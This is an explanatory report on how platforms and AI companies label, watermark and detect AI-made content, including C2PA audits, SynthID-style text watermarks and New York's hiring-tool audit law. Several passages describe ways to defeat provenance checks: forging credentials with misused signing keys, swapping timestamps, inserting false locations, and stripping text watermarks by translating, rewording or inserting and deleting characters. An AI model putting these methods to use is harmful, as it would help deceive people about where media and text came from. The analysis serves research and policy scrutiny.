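Indicator, a publication about digital deception, carried out the first audit in October 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own AI tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, which they could have done without another company's cooperation.

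The second audit, in March 2026, tested content made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI on the same five platforms. Indicator found that the results depended on the tool that made the file, the device used to upload it and the platform. Every platform except Instagram did better than in October, but some of the improvement may come from a change in the test content, because the October audit had included content from TikTok's own tool.

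The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, worked out why many of the labels were missing. OpenAI and Google put the statement that a file is AI-made inside a C2PA manifest. Meta puts it in an older, unsigned metadata field that IPTC designed. IPTC concluded that the platforms were looking in different places:

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What the platform seems to read |
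|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA manifests, but not the IPTC field |
| Pinterest | 67% | Both, but not the more complex manifests that Google uses |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's manifests, but not the IPTC field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the IPTC field |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | The IPTC field, but not C2PA manifests |

LinkedIn labelled everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest labelled content from OpenAI and Meta but missed Google's. If each toolmaker supplied about a third of the posts, this would explain why both platforms scored 67%. The pattern also means that their systems worked almost perfectly on the formats they could read.

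Both audits measured only how often platforms missed AI-made content, not how often they mislabelled real photographs. A platform that labelled every picture as AI-made would therefore have scored 100%. The posts were also easier to label than those of someone trying to deceive people, who would probably remove the metadata first or use a tool that adds none.

### The audit of detectors

The third audit covered makers of AI tools instead of platforms. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and required large providers of generative AI to offer a free public tool that detects their own content. Later that month, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies that commercial estimates of web traffic put above the law's threshold of one million monthly users. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe and Midjourney, and makers of AI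 voices, music and video avatars.

Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests on the detectors that did exist, and only one recognised all the images made by its own company's AI.

Price is a poor explanation for the missing detectors, because these are large companies and one that already signs its files could build a basic checker from free software. A watermark detector takes more work to build, and Young and colleagues warn that it can help attackers remove the watermark. A company might reasonably want to limit access to its detector because of that exposure, but that is different from offering no detector.

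### Credentials on news sites

The audits started with files that should have carried a signal. IPTC has instead collected images from websites and checked how many have a manifest. By July 2026, it had found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, according to its *C2PA content credentials*.

IPTC does not state how it chose the sites. The sites it lists as having manifests are mostly news outlets, in countries including Kazakhstan, Chad, Japan and Nepal, and four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website. Without those four, the share is about 0.16%. The sample therefore can't represent the web as a whole, and it provides very little evidence about AI-made images on social media. Most pictures on news sites are presumably photographs, which have a manifest only if the camera or the publisher added one and the website preserved it.

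OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any of them, although Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon sell cameras that support the standard. Adobe's software may have re-signed a few photographs that were first signed by a camera. Still, the largest group of signed images in this sample of mainly news images came from an AI company, whereas the standard's early supporters had hoped to certify genuine photographs.

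Thirteen of the 15 manifests were valid. One had an expired certificate, and another had a hash that no longer matched its image, which IPTC says typically happens when a website's delivery system compresses a picture. The crawl can't show how many other images lost their manifests before IPTC saw them.

PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* offers an explanation for the lack of signed photographs. In 2025, the photography site asked camera makers why they were moving slowly and learned that many were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system. The publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it, which is the coordination problem described earlier. PetaPixel also tested a browser extension that displays credentials and found it mostly useless because hardly any published photographs had them.

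### Cost or lack of interest

Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. He didn't name the platforms or say how many. If he is right, these platforms have already done most of the technical work. Adding a visible label to a post would take little more, so something other than verification cost must be stopping them. They may be concerned about the label's effects, such as lower engagement with posts marked as AI.

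The comparison between companies is also evidence against cost as the explanation. Meta is far richer than Pinterest and sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Instagram labelled 14% of the posts in March and Pinterest labelled 67%. Instagram has many more uploads to handle, but Meta also has far more engineers and computers to handle them. By March, before SSL.com introduced free certificates, Google had begun to add C2PA data more consistently and most platforms had improved, so the free certificates can't have caused either change.

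Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to adopt C2PA immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it". Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that labelling was not the platforms' highest priority. Quinn's organisation promotes metadata standards and may underestimate how difficult they are to use, but IPTC's findings support his point. LinkedIn already reads complex signed manifests, and reading Meta's simple text field as well should be much easier.

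LinkedIn might have a reason to ignore that field, however. Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, warn that anyone can edit unsigned metadata, so a platform that displays it may mislead its users. Meta could solve this problem by signing its files, as its fellow coalition members do.

The platforms have said little publicly about what is delaying them. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the October results and told Indicator, without agreeing to be quoted, that labelling was a work in progress. Google and LinkedIn did not respond. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, urged companies to name any real technical obstacles so that others could help solve them.

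Platforms face some real obstacles to labelling AI-made images and video. The C2PA standard is flexible enough that two valid manifests can look very different, which is why Pinterest could read OpenAI's but not Google's. C2PA released new versions in January and April 2026, so software for reading manifests needs regular maintenance. Phones and computers can remove metadata before a platform receives the file. Platforms must also decide how much AI editing makes a picture "AI-made". Someone could make a trivial AI edit to a genuine news photograph, get an accurate manifest that records the use of AI, and use the platform's label to discredit the photograph. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack and recommend showing viewers which part of a picture has changed.

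These obstacles justify some caution but don't explain the whole pattern. Young and colleagues, who are unusually worried about misleading labels, still say platforms should display validated C2PA manifests by default. The obstacles are also much the same for every platform, yet the results ranged from 14% to 67%.

Lack of will and high cost partly overlap as explanations. Viewers receive most of the benefit of a label, so even a few months of engineering may seem too expensive to a platform.

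### Flaws in the standard

Platforms might also hesitate because they doubt that Content Credentials are sound. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) carried out what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They used formal methods, building a mathematical model of the system and searching it for possible attacks, and also tested real products.

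C2PA's specifications make two security claims, that a checker can detect any tampering with the credential and that it can detect changes to the protected parts of the file. Golaszewski and colleagues add three goals. The signing tool and the checker should agree on when the tool signed the file, different checkers should reach the same verdict, and a checker should detect a change to any part of the file. The researchers conclude that C2PA fails on all five.

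The most serious problem is stolen or misused keys. When a key is compromised, the certificate authority can revoke its certificate, but C2PA doesn't require checkers to look for revoked certificates. Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's checkers still marked the signature as valid, another company's checker marked it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

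Other weaknesses affect the time and place recorded in a credential. An attacker can replace a timestamp without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves location data outside the protected part of the file, so the researchers inserted a false location, and an approved checker displayed it. Credentials can also stop working through age alone. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

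An attacker with a compromised key can therefore forge a credential without breaking the cryptography, which makes the claim "this signing tool produced this record" less secure than it first appears. According to a milder description of a talk by the same team, on the website of UMBC, the university where most of the researchers work, C2PA achieves its limited goal of making tampering evident, but that goal is insufficient. The two assessments may differ in whether they assume that signing keys stay safe.

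C2PA does not appear to have published a reply, but its 2025 explanation, which predates the analysis, defends some of the same choices. C2PA argues there that certificates of this kind have worked for more than 30 years, and that devices without an internet connection can't always obtain a timestamp or check for revocation when they sign, though tools can add both later. It also presents the conformance programme as assurance that products follow the rules. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme relies largely on companies' own reports and certifies products without technical review. SSL.com's guide, however, describes a technical evaluation.

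Fixing these flaws would have some drawbacks. The independent product audits that the researchers recommend would make conformance more expensive. Checking for revoked certificates can reveal what someone is looking at, because the checker may have to ask the certificate authority about a particular certificate. C2PA made the check optional for that reason. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that downloading a complete list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the standard forbids it. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 and none of the remaining ones in version 2.4.

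The flaws are a good reason for courts and newsrooms to be careful with signed photographs, and they may help explain why camera makers have moved slowly. They are a much weaker explanation for the results of Indicator's audits. Those files had genuine, recent records identifying them as AI-made, and a person who wants to pass off an AI image as real would remove the record instead of forging one. The first two audits also took place before the researchers published their analysis.

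### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The markings must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Feasibility takes into account "the costs of implementation", according to the text of the article quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A provider can therefore argue that a method is too expensive to be required, although the article sets no cost threshold.

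The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The European Commission also published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. It had simplified an earlier draft to reduce the burden on companies, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that the final code commits companies to providing a way to detect their content. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, but Indicator counted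 only 82 that had signed the section containing the detection commitment.

California's law has changed several times, starting when the Legislature postponed it from January to August 2026. The August version required large providers to offer a detector, give users the option of a visible label and embed a hidden disclosure in every AI-made image, video or audio file. The disclosure had to identify the provider, the system and the time of creation, and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. Young and colleagues say current technology cannot achieve that permanence.

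SB 1000 rewrote these rules on 30 September and took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the law extends the duties to generative AI systems of any size that are publicly accessible in California, and drops the optional visible label. The law also lets a provider rely on another company's detector and restrict access to a detector to prevent misuse. A repeat of Indicator's August audit might therefore find fewer apparent violations even if none of the seven companies had built anything since.

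SB 1000 also requires hidden disclosures to work with widely recognised industry standards. In a statement included in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), Senator Becker, the bill's author, explains that an earlier amendment required large platforms to read data only if it followed such standards, but nothing required toolmakers to produce data that platforms could read.

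California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and TechInformed reports that each day counts as a separate violation. If a missing detector is one violation per day, a year without one would cost a company about $1.8 million. That could matter to a small company, but it is trivial for Google or Meta. The total could be far higher if courts treated every unmarked image as a separate violation.

Evidence of compliance is still scarce. Gonzalez reported in the trade publication Compliance Week that the missing detectors appeared to violate the California law. As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have published compliance figures for the European deadline of 2 December.

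Most of these duties fall on the companies that make AI tools, not on the platforms where people see the results. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect provenance data that follows recognised standards, preserve it where technically feasible and show it to users. The cost of reading a manifest will be about the same before and after the deadline, so if Instagram's labelling rate then rises sharply, the earlier rate probably reflected a lack of incentive. If the rate stays near 14%, either the technical obstacles are worse than IPTC believes or the penalties are too small to matter to Meta.

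## Experiments and surveys on what labels cost the company that applies them

A company that labels its AI output can lose customers who don't want others to know they used AI, even if the label costs almost nothing to add. Text watermarks are a good test of this because they need so little extra computing that running costs can hardly explain a company's refusal to use them. OpenAI had a text watermark ready for about a year but didn't release it, while Google put a similar one into its chatbot.

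### OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users

In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported on internal OpenAI documents about a watermark for ChatGPT's writing. The documents put the watermark's detection rate at 99.9% when there was enough text, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Built Text Watermarking Solution to Detect AI-Generated Content*. OpenAI had debated the tool for about two years, and releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button" (The Decoder, *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it*, 2024).

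Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's account of two surveys from April 2023. In one, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users thought such a tool would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

That 30% is hard to convert into an estimate of lost use, because the users were predicting their own behaviour and the figure doesn't show how much less they would use ChatGPT. If all users were equally active, total use would fall by 3% if that 30% cut back by a tenth, and by 30% if they stopped using it altogether. The condition about a rival also implies that much of the loss would disappear if every provider had to add a watermark.

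OpenAI's public explanation didn't mention losing users. In an August 2024 update to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company called the watermark "highly accurate" but gave several reasons for caution:

- It was trivial to defeat. A user could translate the text, have another model reword it, or ask ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then delete the characters.
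- It could stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid, such as non-native English speakers.
- Even a low rate of false positives would produce many of them across a large volume of text.
- Images, video and audio seemed riskier, so OpenAI had dealt with those first.

The first reason can't be the whole explanation, because earlier that year OpenAI had begun attaching Content Credentials to its images while acknowledging in the same post that people could remove them. False positives do distinguish the two cases, since a signed record doesn't appear on a human's work by chance. Non-native speakers can be harmed even when the detector is right. That harm affects the user first, and then OpenAI if the user leaves.

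### How SynthID changes the choice of words

Google's watermark is called SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the principle behind it, which Anthropic has since adopted for its own models. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word and picks one at random. The watermark replaces the ordinary random numbers used for this choice with numbers calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words.

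Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and considers "overcast" and "grey" equally likely. A simplified version of SynthID works like this:

1. The software uses the key and the preceding words to give each possible next word a score of 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, the scores look random.
2. It draws two candidates according to the model's own probabilities. Both may be the same word.
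3. It keeps the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random.
4. To check a text later, someone with the key recalculates the scores and counts the ones.

Half the time, the two draws are the same word and the average score is 0.5. Otherwise the software keeps the higher of two random scores, which averages 0.75. Watermarked words therefore average 0.625, while words from any other source average 0.5. Over 200 such choices, a watermarked text would have about 125 scores of 1, compared with about 100 for an unmarked text. A detector that flags texts with at least 117 would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts and catch about 89% of watermarked ones. With 50 choices and a similar false-positive rate, it would catch about a quarter of watermarked texts.

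The signal also weakens when the model has less choice. If it gives one word a 90% probability, both draws are the same word 82% of the time, and the average score falls to 0.545. This is why watermarks work poorly on mathematics, code and short factual answers. The full system puts more candidates through several rounds of this contest, which strengthens the signal.

Neither word has an advantage before the scores are known, so "grey" still appears in about half of such sentences. Nature Asia's summary of the 2024 paper on SynthID-Text calls this the "non-distorting" mode. A second mode makes the watermark easier to detect but slightly lowers text quality.

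### The test on 20 million Gemini responses

Google tested the watermark on live traffic to its Gemini chatbot. It served a watermarked model to some users and an unwatermarked one to others, then compared how often each group gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference. In a separate study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

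Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure, but a sample of that size would probably have revealed even a small drop in quality. The researchers also found that the watermark added very little computation. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind named three design goals: accurate detection, unchanged quality, and low computing requirements at large scale.

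Google's results are compatible with OpenAI's survey because Google measured whether people liked the answers, while OpenAI asked how people would react if others could detect that they had used ChatGPT. A student might find a watermarked essay excellent and still switch to another chatbot to avoid being caught.

### Why the two companies chose differently

The most likely explanation is that the two products were different. The Journal's report describes OpenAI's project as an anti-cheating tool, which would be useful only if teachers or publishers could run the detector. Google released code that other developers could use with their own keys, but detecting Gemini's text requires Google's key. As long as Google kept that key private, teachers could not use the watermark to catch Gemini users, so those users had little reason to leave.

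OpenAI may also have had more to lose, because it depended heavily on ChatGPT while Google earned most of its money from advertising. Willison argues that watermarking is ineffective and puts a company at a disadvantage when users can choose among several capable models. Google faced the same competition but adopted watermarking anyway. The survey shows that OpenAI knew it might lose users, but neither company has published the discussions behind its decision, so it is unclear whether that risk determined OpenAI's choice.

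### The same watermark inside and outside the EU

OpenAI changed its approach on 5 October 2026, when its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presented a watermark called textGrain as a response to the European Union's AI Act, whose marking rules cover text as well as images. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) quotes a report that watermarked and unwatermarked text performed similarly on OpenAI's benchmarks.

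Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI would turn on text watermarking by default over the following weeks for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Elsewhere, the watermark would stay off unless a business customer using OpenAI's programming interface turned it on for certain models. OpenAI said the regional launch would let it learn from real use. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, the company has not said whether the watermark will become the default worldwide.

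The law can explain why OpenAI made the watermark a default in Paris but not in New York. The cost of running the software is presumably about the same in both cities, so it can't explain the difference. The difference also fits the survey, since OpenAI's rivals have to mark their text in the EU too. But OpenAI would probably have made the same choice if it expected a default watermark outside the EU to lose it no users but bring no benefit.

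Anthropic, by contrast, announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark text everywhere, because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It thereby accepted the situation that had worried ChatGPT users, in which one company watermarks its text and a rival doesn't. Some customers objected strongly. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argued that a writing tool should not sacrifice any clarity or quality to hide clues about a text's origin.

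Anthropic says watermarking has no practical effect on quality, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts rejected claims that it makes AI writing worse. Goedecke, in *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, tested readers of a blog and found that they couldn't tell which text was watermarked. A watermark that readers can't perceive can still annoy customers who know it is there. Goedecke asked whether the announcement would cause a mass exodus from Claude, but nobody appears to have published usage figures to show whether it did.

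### Who can run the detector

The companies have been slower to offer text detectors than watermarks. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, although anyone can use its tools for checking images and audio. Anthropic promised a detection service in August. The EU's grace period for existing systems ended on 2 December 2026. That day, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that the public still lacked effective tools. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal began this family of watermarks, told Byrne he was "disappointed".

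Restricting the detector keeps users from being exposed, but OpenAI also has a reasonable argument for the restriction. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, textGrain's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. Rates for mathematics were substantially lower. These rates are well below the 99.9% in the 2023 documents, which applied only when there was enough text and may describe a different method.

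Suppose a university checks 10,000 short answers, of which ChatGPT wrote 1,000. The detector would flag about 800 of those and wrongly flag about 90 others, so roughly one accusation in ten would be false. OpenAI also found that the detection rate fell to 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words. The detector would then catch only 170 of ChatGPT's answers and still wrongly flag 90 others, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. Doubts about reliability could therefore keep OpenAI from releasing a detector even if it had no fear of losing users.

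### Likes on labelled TikTok posts

Labels on social media show more directly how people respond, because everyone can see them. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024), later published in the Journal of Consumer Research, studied TikTok posts from before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI-generated content. Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* puts the sample at about a million posts. Posts with a disclosure got 7–8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall than comparable posts without one, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*.

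The TikTok data are observational, meaning the researchers did not choose which posts carried a label. Creators who disclose their use of AI may differ from those who don't, for example by making less appealing posts. TikTok may also recommend labelled posts to fewer people, leaving fewer viewers to like them.

Carney and colleagues therefore also ran eight preregistered experiments, which showed that disclosure itself lowers engagement. Participants assumed that the creator had put in less effort, so they felt less personally connected to the creator. This difference in connection disappeared when the disclosure named Photoshop's neural filters, which sound like more work than a generic AI label suggests. The experiments are better evidence of causation than the TikTok data, which better indicate the size of the drop on a real platform.

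Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people and found that participants consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had produced it (abstract in Lewis 2026, *Selling Advice*). This suggests another reason for users to dislike a text watermark, since honest readers who check it might value the users' work less. A study in *Electronic Markets* found that people engaged less with content labelled as AI-made, especially when AI seemed to have done most of the creative work.

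But a 2025 experiment with 911 people, which Sherlock Communications also summarises, found no significant change in how likely participants were to like, comment on or share labelled posts, even though the labels helped them recognise AI content. That doesn't rule out an effect as small as TikTok's. Suppose two equal groups had each seen one post, and 30% of the group without labels had liked it. A 7% drop would mean about 28% of the group with labels liked it. With so few people, the difference would have to be about six percentage points to be statistically significant. The experiment may have been more sensitive, because researchers can show each person several posts.

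The wording of the label may explain some of the disagreement. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 760 people on simulated versions of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili and found that reactions depended on whether the label was clear or ambiguous.

### What a platform loses

When a creator loses 7% of likes, the platform may lose nothing, because viewers may spend the same time on other posts. If a tenth of all posts carried a label and each lost 7% of its engagement, the platform would lose at most 0.7% of its total engagement, provided that the labels didn't affect other posts or drive creators away. Even 0.7% could be worth a lot of money to a company that sells advertising, though labels might recover some of it by increasing trust. In a 2025 Ipsos survey across 30 countries, 79% of respondents said companies should have to disclose their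 use of AI, but OpenAI's surveys suggest people can support disclosure in general and still avoid a product that exposes their own use.

None of these studies observed a platform deciding whether to label. Pinterest labelled far more of Indicator's test posts than Instagram did, and a general dislike of AI labels can't easily explain that difference unless Instagram's users react much more strongly or Meta cares more about small losses. TikTok introduced its disclosure rule before Carney and colleagues could measure the effect. The platforms could run the same comparison on their own users at little expense, but none appears to have published one.

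## Audits required by law

A company that fears what an audit will show can decline to run one unless the law requires it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring tools, yet few employers seem to have published one. The price of an audit is one possible reason. Catching violators may also be too expensive for the city, or the law's wording may let too many employers avoid the requirement.

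### What a bias audit measures

When there are more than two groups, the auditor gets each group's impact ratio by comparing it with the most successful one. The law requires separate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which comes with the final rules, illustrates the calculation with invented data that a vendor has pooled from several employers. Three of the groups look like this:

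| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

The tool in this example also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. The auditor has to report how many there were but leaves them out of the ratios. If 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the Black selection rate would be 170 out of 412, or 41.3%, and the impact ratio would fall below the four-fifths mark.

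A single selection can also change a small group's ratio a lot. In the example, 7 of the 17 Native American women were selected, which gives a ratio of 0.79 compared with white men, the group with the highest selection rate. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report its numbers and justify the exclusion.

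When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for all applicants. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the published audits for using measures that don't reflect how employers use the tools.

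Even when the method is correct, somebody has to check the numbers. The city's own example lists 204 successful Hispanic applicants out of 408 in one table, which gives an impact ratio of 0.97, but 172 out of 395 in another, which gives 0.84.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

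An employer that gives a hiring tool's score 50% of the weight, an interview 30% and a CV 20% needs an audit, because the score counts more than any other factor. An employer that gives the score and the interview 40% each does not, even if it uses the same software on the same applicants. Outsiders can't see which weights an employer uses.

This is why *Null Compliance* refuses to call a missing audit a violation. About five months after enforcement began, the study's 155 student investigators played the part of job seekers. The 18 employers with audit reports made up 5% of the 391 in the sample, and only 13, or 3%, had posted notices telling applicants about an automated tool. The study lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

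- The employer has no automated hiring tool.
- It has a tool but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit but considers publication too risky.
- It notifies applicants by email or post, which the law allows.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

The researchers could count the employers that showed they were complying, but not those that were breaking the law. They call this lack of public knowledge "null compliance".

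The list doesn't include the price of an audit, but price could explain the third reason, because an employer that finds audits expensive has a motive to decide that it doesn't need one. Fear of the result would give it the same motive, and *Null Compliance* emphasises this fear more than price. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish an unfavourable audit, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines.

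### What employers have published

The 18 employers had posted only 13 different reports, according to Gerchick and colleagues' account of the study. Those reports contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. A fifth of the ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

The high ratios could mean that the tools treat applicants fairly, or that vendors have designed them to meet the four-fifths rule. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion may also explain them, since an employer with a poor ratio can decide that the law doesn't apply and post nothing. The economic models predict this behavior when firms fear the consequences of a poor result. Confirming this explanation would require the unpublished audits.

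Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found their 116 audits in 44 reports. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although companies with billions of dollars in revenue can afford an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. The true gap is smaller than the difference between those figures, because not all such software makes decisions that the law covers, and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

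Some employers and auditors also overwrote old audits by posting each new report at the same web address. Gerchick's team had to drop one report from their data because it vanished before they had saved a proper copy. An applicant or regulator who wants to know whether a tool has become fairer may have no earlier report to compare with the current one.

### How the city looked for violations

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relies mostly on complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

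One reason may be that complaints got lost. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. But a working hotline might not have produced many more complaints. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know an employer used, and employers that ignore the law probably don't send the notices that would tell them.

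The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of those who conducted them, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

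These 17 problems are only potential violations, and the department declined to investigate all of them fully. All 32 companies had already published an audit, and the department had taken their names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows how carelessly the department read the audits it had, but it can't be used to estimate how many employers had no audit.

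It isn't clear how far the department could have gone to find those employers. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the state auditors concluded that it could look for violations without waiting for complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, which suggests that lack of legal power was not the main obstacle.

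### Staff, priorities and the changes of 2026

The city made the department responsible for enforcing the law but did not give it the means to do so. Mayuga (2025), then the commissioner, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. Mayuga described an "education-first approach".

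In its reply to the state auditors, the department again mentioned limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance because the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violators that didn't depend on complaints.

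The department enforces other laws vigorously. Hearing Hearings' *FY 2027 Preliminary Budget Hearing*, an unofficial record of a council hearing in early 2026, reports that it has about 387 staff for its own work, including about 40 enforcement lawyers. The department carried out 1,230 investigations in a year. The law on protected time off alone drew 525 complaints in 2025 and led to 305 investigations and $4.5 million for workers. A settlement with Starbucks over work schedules was worth $38.9 million.

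Workers usually know when an employer has refused them leave, and a successful case wins them money. Investigating a hiring tool requires technical knowledge that the department says it lacks, and may end in a fine of a few hundred dollars. A department with 40 lawyers therefore has good reason to take the leave case. In the inspection game, this corresponds to a high cost of inspecting hiring tools and a low benefit from catching a violation.

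Enforcement may now be changing. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, became commissioner in January 2026. Levine's early priorities were hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By November, WilmerHale was reporting a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a focus on algorithmic decision-making. The firm advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

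The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and a City Council bill introduced in May would create an office in the department to handle complaints about AI. If many more employers publish audits in 2027 while the price stays about the same, weak enforcement was probably a bigger obstacle than price.

### Comparing the audit with the fine

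The maximum fine for a first violation is $500. Each later violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500, and each day that an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or 365 days at $1,500. An employer that also fails to notify applicants could owe more, because each missing notice is another violation. Actual fines might be lower, since in 2022 the department proposed charging $375 for a first violation.

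Suppose an audit costs $20,000, a round number for illustration, since the price depends on the tool, the data and the auditor. The chance of being caught also has to be a rough guess. Two complaints in two years average one a year. If 1,000 employers use covered tools without an audit, and each complaint exposes a different one and always leads to a fine, an employer's chance of being fined is 1 in 1,000 each year.

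| What the city fines the employer for | Maximum fine | Expected fine per year | Chance of being caught that would justify a $20,000 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $500 | $0.50 | None is high enough |
| 30 days | $44,000 | $44 | 45% |
| Every day for a year | $546,500 | $547 | 3.7% |

The last fine is slightly below the figure in *Null Compliance* because the first day costs at most $500.

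Nobody knows how many employers lack a required audit. If it were 100 instead of 1,000, the highest expected fine would be about $5,500, still well below the assumed audit price of $20,000. The calculation also assumes that every complaint succeeds, which overstates the strength of the city's enforcement. Under the original assumptions, an employer that cared only about fines would not buy an audit even if the price fell to $2,000.

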